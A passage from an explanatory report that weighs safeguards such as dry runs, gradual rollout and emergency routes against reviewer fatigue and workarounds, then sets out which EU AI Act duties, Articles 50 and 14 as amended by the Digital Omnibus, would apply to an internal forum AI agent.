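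A dry run could reduce both problems by selecting the changes that need a person's attention. Suppose it flags the 30 changes that would open data to the most people, and these include four of the five dangerous ones. Review would take ten hours, and about one flagged change in eight would be dangerous, so reviewers would have a reason to stay alert. But the fifth dangerous change would get no human review. Amazon's plan to add "controlled friction" only to the most critical parts of its retail site involved a similar compromise.

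Gradual rollout slows good changes along with bad ones. That could do harm in an emergency, such as when engineers need to close an exposure quickly. Companies can provide a faster route for emergencies, but engineers under pressure may start to use it for ordinary work.

A safeguard can also fail because people find it tedious and work around it. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could not avoid the forcing designs, but employees often can avoid a safeguard. An engineer tired of requesting access might ask once for very broad permissions, which would make the next mistake more damaging. The safeguards most likely to last are therefore those that add little work or delay when nothing is wrong, such as a dry run that takes a few seconds.

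### What EU law would require

The EU's AI Act would probably require an internal forum agent to identify itself as AI, but not require a person to check its answers. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, providers must ensure that people interacting directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must be clear and reach people by their first interaction, so a footer that readers overlook might not be enough. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can count as a provider, so the duty would probably cover such an agent if employees used it in the EU. Article 50's rule on labeling AI-written text would not apply, because it concerns text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the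 output, which it calls automation bias, and can disregard or override the output. An agent that answers engineers' technical questions would not normally be high-risk, though one that evaluated employees or served as a safety component of critical infrastructure could be. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Neither article applied in March 2026, and nothing published indicates that the asker worked in the EU.
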